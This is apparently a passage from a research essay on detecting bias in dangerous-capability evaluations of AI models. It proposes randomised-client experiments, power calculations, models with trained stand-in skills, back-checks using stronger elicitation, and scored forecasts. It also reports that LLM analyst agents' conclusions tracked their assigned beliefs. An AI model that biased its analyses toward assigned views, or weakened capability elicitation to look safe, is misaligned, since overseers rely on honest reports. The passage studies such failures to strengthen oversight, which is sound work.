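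The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap among human teams, although the human figure comes from the disputed experiment. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare, the agents' gap shrank but didn't disappear, so some of the bias didn't depend on a real pattern in the data.

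An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The agents' logs were more informative than these reviews, because they showed when the two sides' results diverged. The results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked a result to report. With similar logs from capability evaluators, researchers could distinguish bias in choosing tests from bias in choosing which results to publish.

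However, an agent told that it believes something may only be acting out a role. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that excluding runs that didn't comply with its requirements narrowed the differences between personas but didn't eliminate them. Neither experiment gave the agents anything to gain from their conclusions.

An organiser could measure how a client affects human judgement by giving analysts identical transcripts of a model attempting dangerous tasks and asking whether the model crosses a written threshold. A random third of the analysts would believe that the developer had hired them, another third that a group campaigning for restrictions had, and the rest that their client was neutral. The neutral group would help show which side's judgements had shifted, which the forensic experiment couldn't do because it compared the two sides only with each other.

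This experiment measures how the client's identity affects analysts' interpretation of the same evidence. It doesn't measure any effect on which tests evaluators choose, how hard they try to elicit capabilities, or what they withhold. Analysts may infer something about the model from the client's name, which would confound the result. For example, they might assume that a developer wouldn't commission a report on a model it thought was dangerous. The organiser should therefore give all analysts the same explanation of why the model was chosen. Analysts may also guess the experiment's purpose and take care to look impartial, which would hide some of the effect.

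### How many analysts it would take

Suppose analysts with a neutral client raise alarms about 50% of the time, and the organiser wants to detect a fall to 30% among those who think they work for the developer. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group. At the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size, it is

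*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.4. The formula gives about 93 analysts per group, or 186 in total. (A simpler version gives 91 per group.) If 10% were likely to drop out, the organiser would need to recruit 104 per group. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more analysts.

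| Alarms fall from 50% to | Analysts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% | 388 |
| 30% | 93 |
| 20% | 39 |
| 10% | 20 |

The calculation assumes one verdict from each analyst. If each analyst judged ten sets of transcripts and the correlation between one analyst's verdicts were 0.3, about 35 analysts per group would be enough to detect a fall to 30%. Recruiting a few hundred people with enough technical training to read transcripts would be expensive but possible. Using language models would cost far less. Each run by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68, so 186 similar runs would cost about $312. These runs would show how language models respond to a client, but they might be weak evidence of how people would respond.

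There are too few evaluation organisations to run the same experiment on them. Splitting the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum into two groups of six would give only about a 10% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%. Even with forty organisations, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall from 50% to 10%.

An organiser could instead randomise the assignments, so that each organisation sometimes worked for a developer and sometimes for a neutral body, as some auditors did in Gujarat. Researchers could then compare each organisation's reports for developers with its reports for the neutral body. But an organisation that hoped for future access might be lenient towards the developer in both roles, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The experiment would also need many evaluations, and developers would have to agree to let someone else decide who hired the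 evaluator.

### Models whose ability the organiser knows

A fall in alarms doesn't measure how much information the reports have lost. Suppose half of the models in an experiment are dangerous, and analysts with a neutral client raise alarms about 85% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the harmless ones. Their verdicts carry 0.39 bits of information. If analysts working for the developer raise alarms about 59% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, their alarm rate is 30% and their verdicts carry 0.35 bits, almost as much. If they instead raise alarms about 45% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones, their alarm rate is still 30%, but their verdicts carry only 0.08 bits.

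To tell these cases apart, the organiser has to know which models have the ability. It could train one copy of a model to perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a specially built computer system, and leave another copy without the skill. Evaluators with randomly assigned clients would then test both copies without knowing which was which. The organiser could measure how often they missed the skill or reported it when it was absent, and therefore how informative their reports are. The results would also reflect differences in how evaluators elicit the skill, which analysts can't detect from transcripts alone.

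A skill that the organiser has trained into a model may be easier or harder to elicit than one the model picked up by itself. Evaluators may also work harder if they suspect they are being tested. The organiser knows only whether the model can do the stand-in task, so the experiment can't show whether evaluators judge real-world danger correctly.

### Back-checks with stronger elicitation

Nobody knows a real model's full ability in advance, but a second team can look for abilities that the evaluator missed. It would repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests with more attempts, better tools and further training of the model. The difference between the two scores gives a minimum for how much ability the original elicitation missed.

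A large difference between the two teams' results can have causes other than bias, and comparing their results on harmless tasks can help separate them. Suppose a developer reports a 20% success rate on dangerous tasks and the second team gets 45%. If the second team also scores 15 points higher on ordinary programming tasks, only the other 10 points could reflect a reluctance to find danger. Even those 10 points might have an innocent cause, because dangerous tasks may need more specialised tools. Randomly assigning clients would also help, since the organiser could compare how much ability evaluators miss when working for different clients.

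Both teams need the same version of the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly test models after developers have added safeguards. If only the second team gets a version without safeguards, the difference between the scores will include the effect of refusals in the first test. If only the developer had that version, refusals could lower the second team's score and hide weak elicitation in the developer's test. The second team should also test soon after the first, or record what it achieves with the tools available at the time of the first test, because elicitation methods improve quickly.

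### Forecasts scored later

An evaluator could also make forecasts that can be checked against later events. For example, it might give a 30% chance that another team will get the model to complete a specified simulated attack within six months. A common score is the square of the error, which would be 0.49 if the team succeeded and 0.09 if it didn't. The evaluator gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

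Scoring many forecasts measures both the evaluator's leaning and its ability to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. If an evaluator forecasts 30% on average and 10% of the events happen, it leans towards alarm by 20 percentage points. Detecting a leaning this large with 80% power would take about 34 independent forecasts. Several forecasts about one model are unlikely to be independent, so collecting enough could take years.

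Forecasts might lean one way because of honest error. To isolate the effect of an audience, the organiser could ask for two forecasts of each event, one for publication and a sealed one that developers and donors would never see. If the published forecasts were consistently more reassuring, pressure from readers would be a likely cause. But evaluators might make the two forecasts match in case the sealed one leaked, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

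Forecasts would work better if they predicted what a later test will find in an unchanged copy of the model rather than whether a real attack will happen, because safeguards added after an alarm wouldn't affect the test result. Even so, an evaluator that cares enough about an immediate ban or release may accept a bad forecasting score months later.
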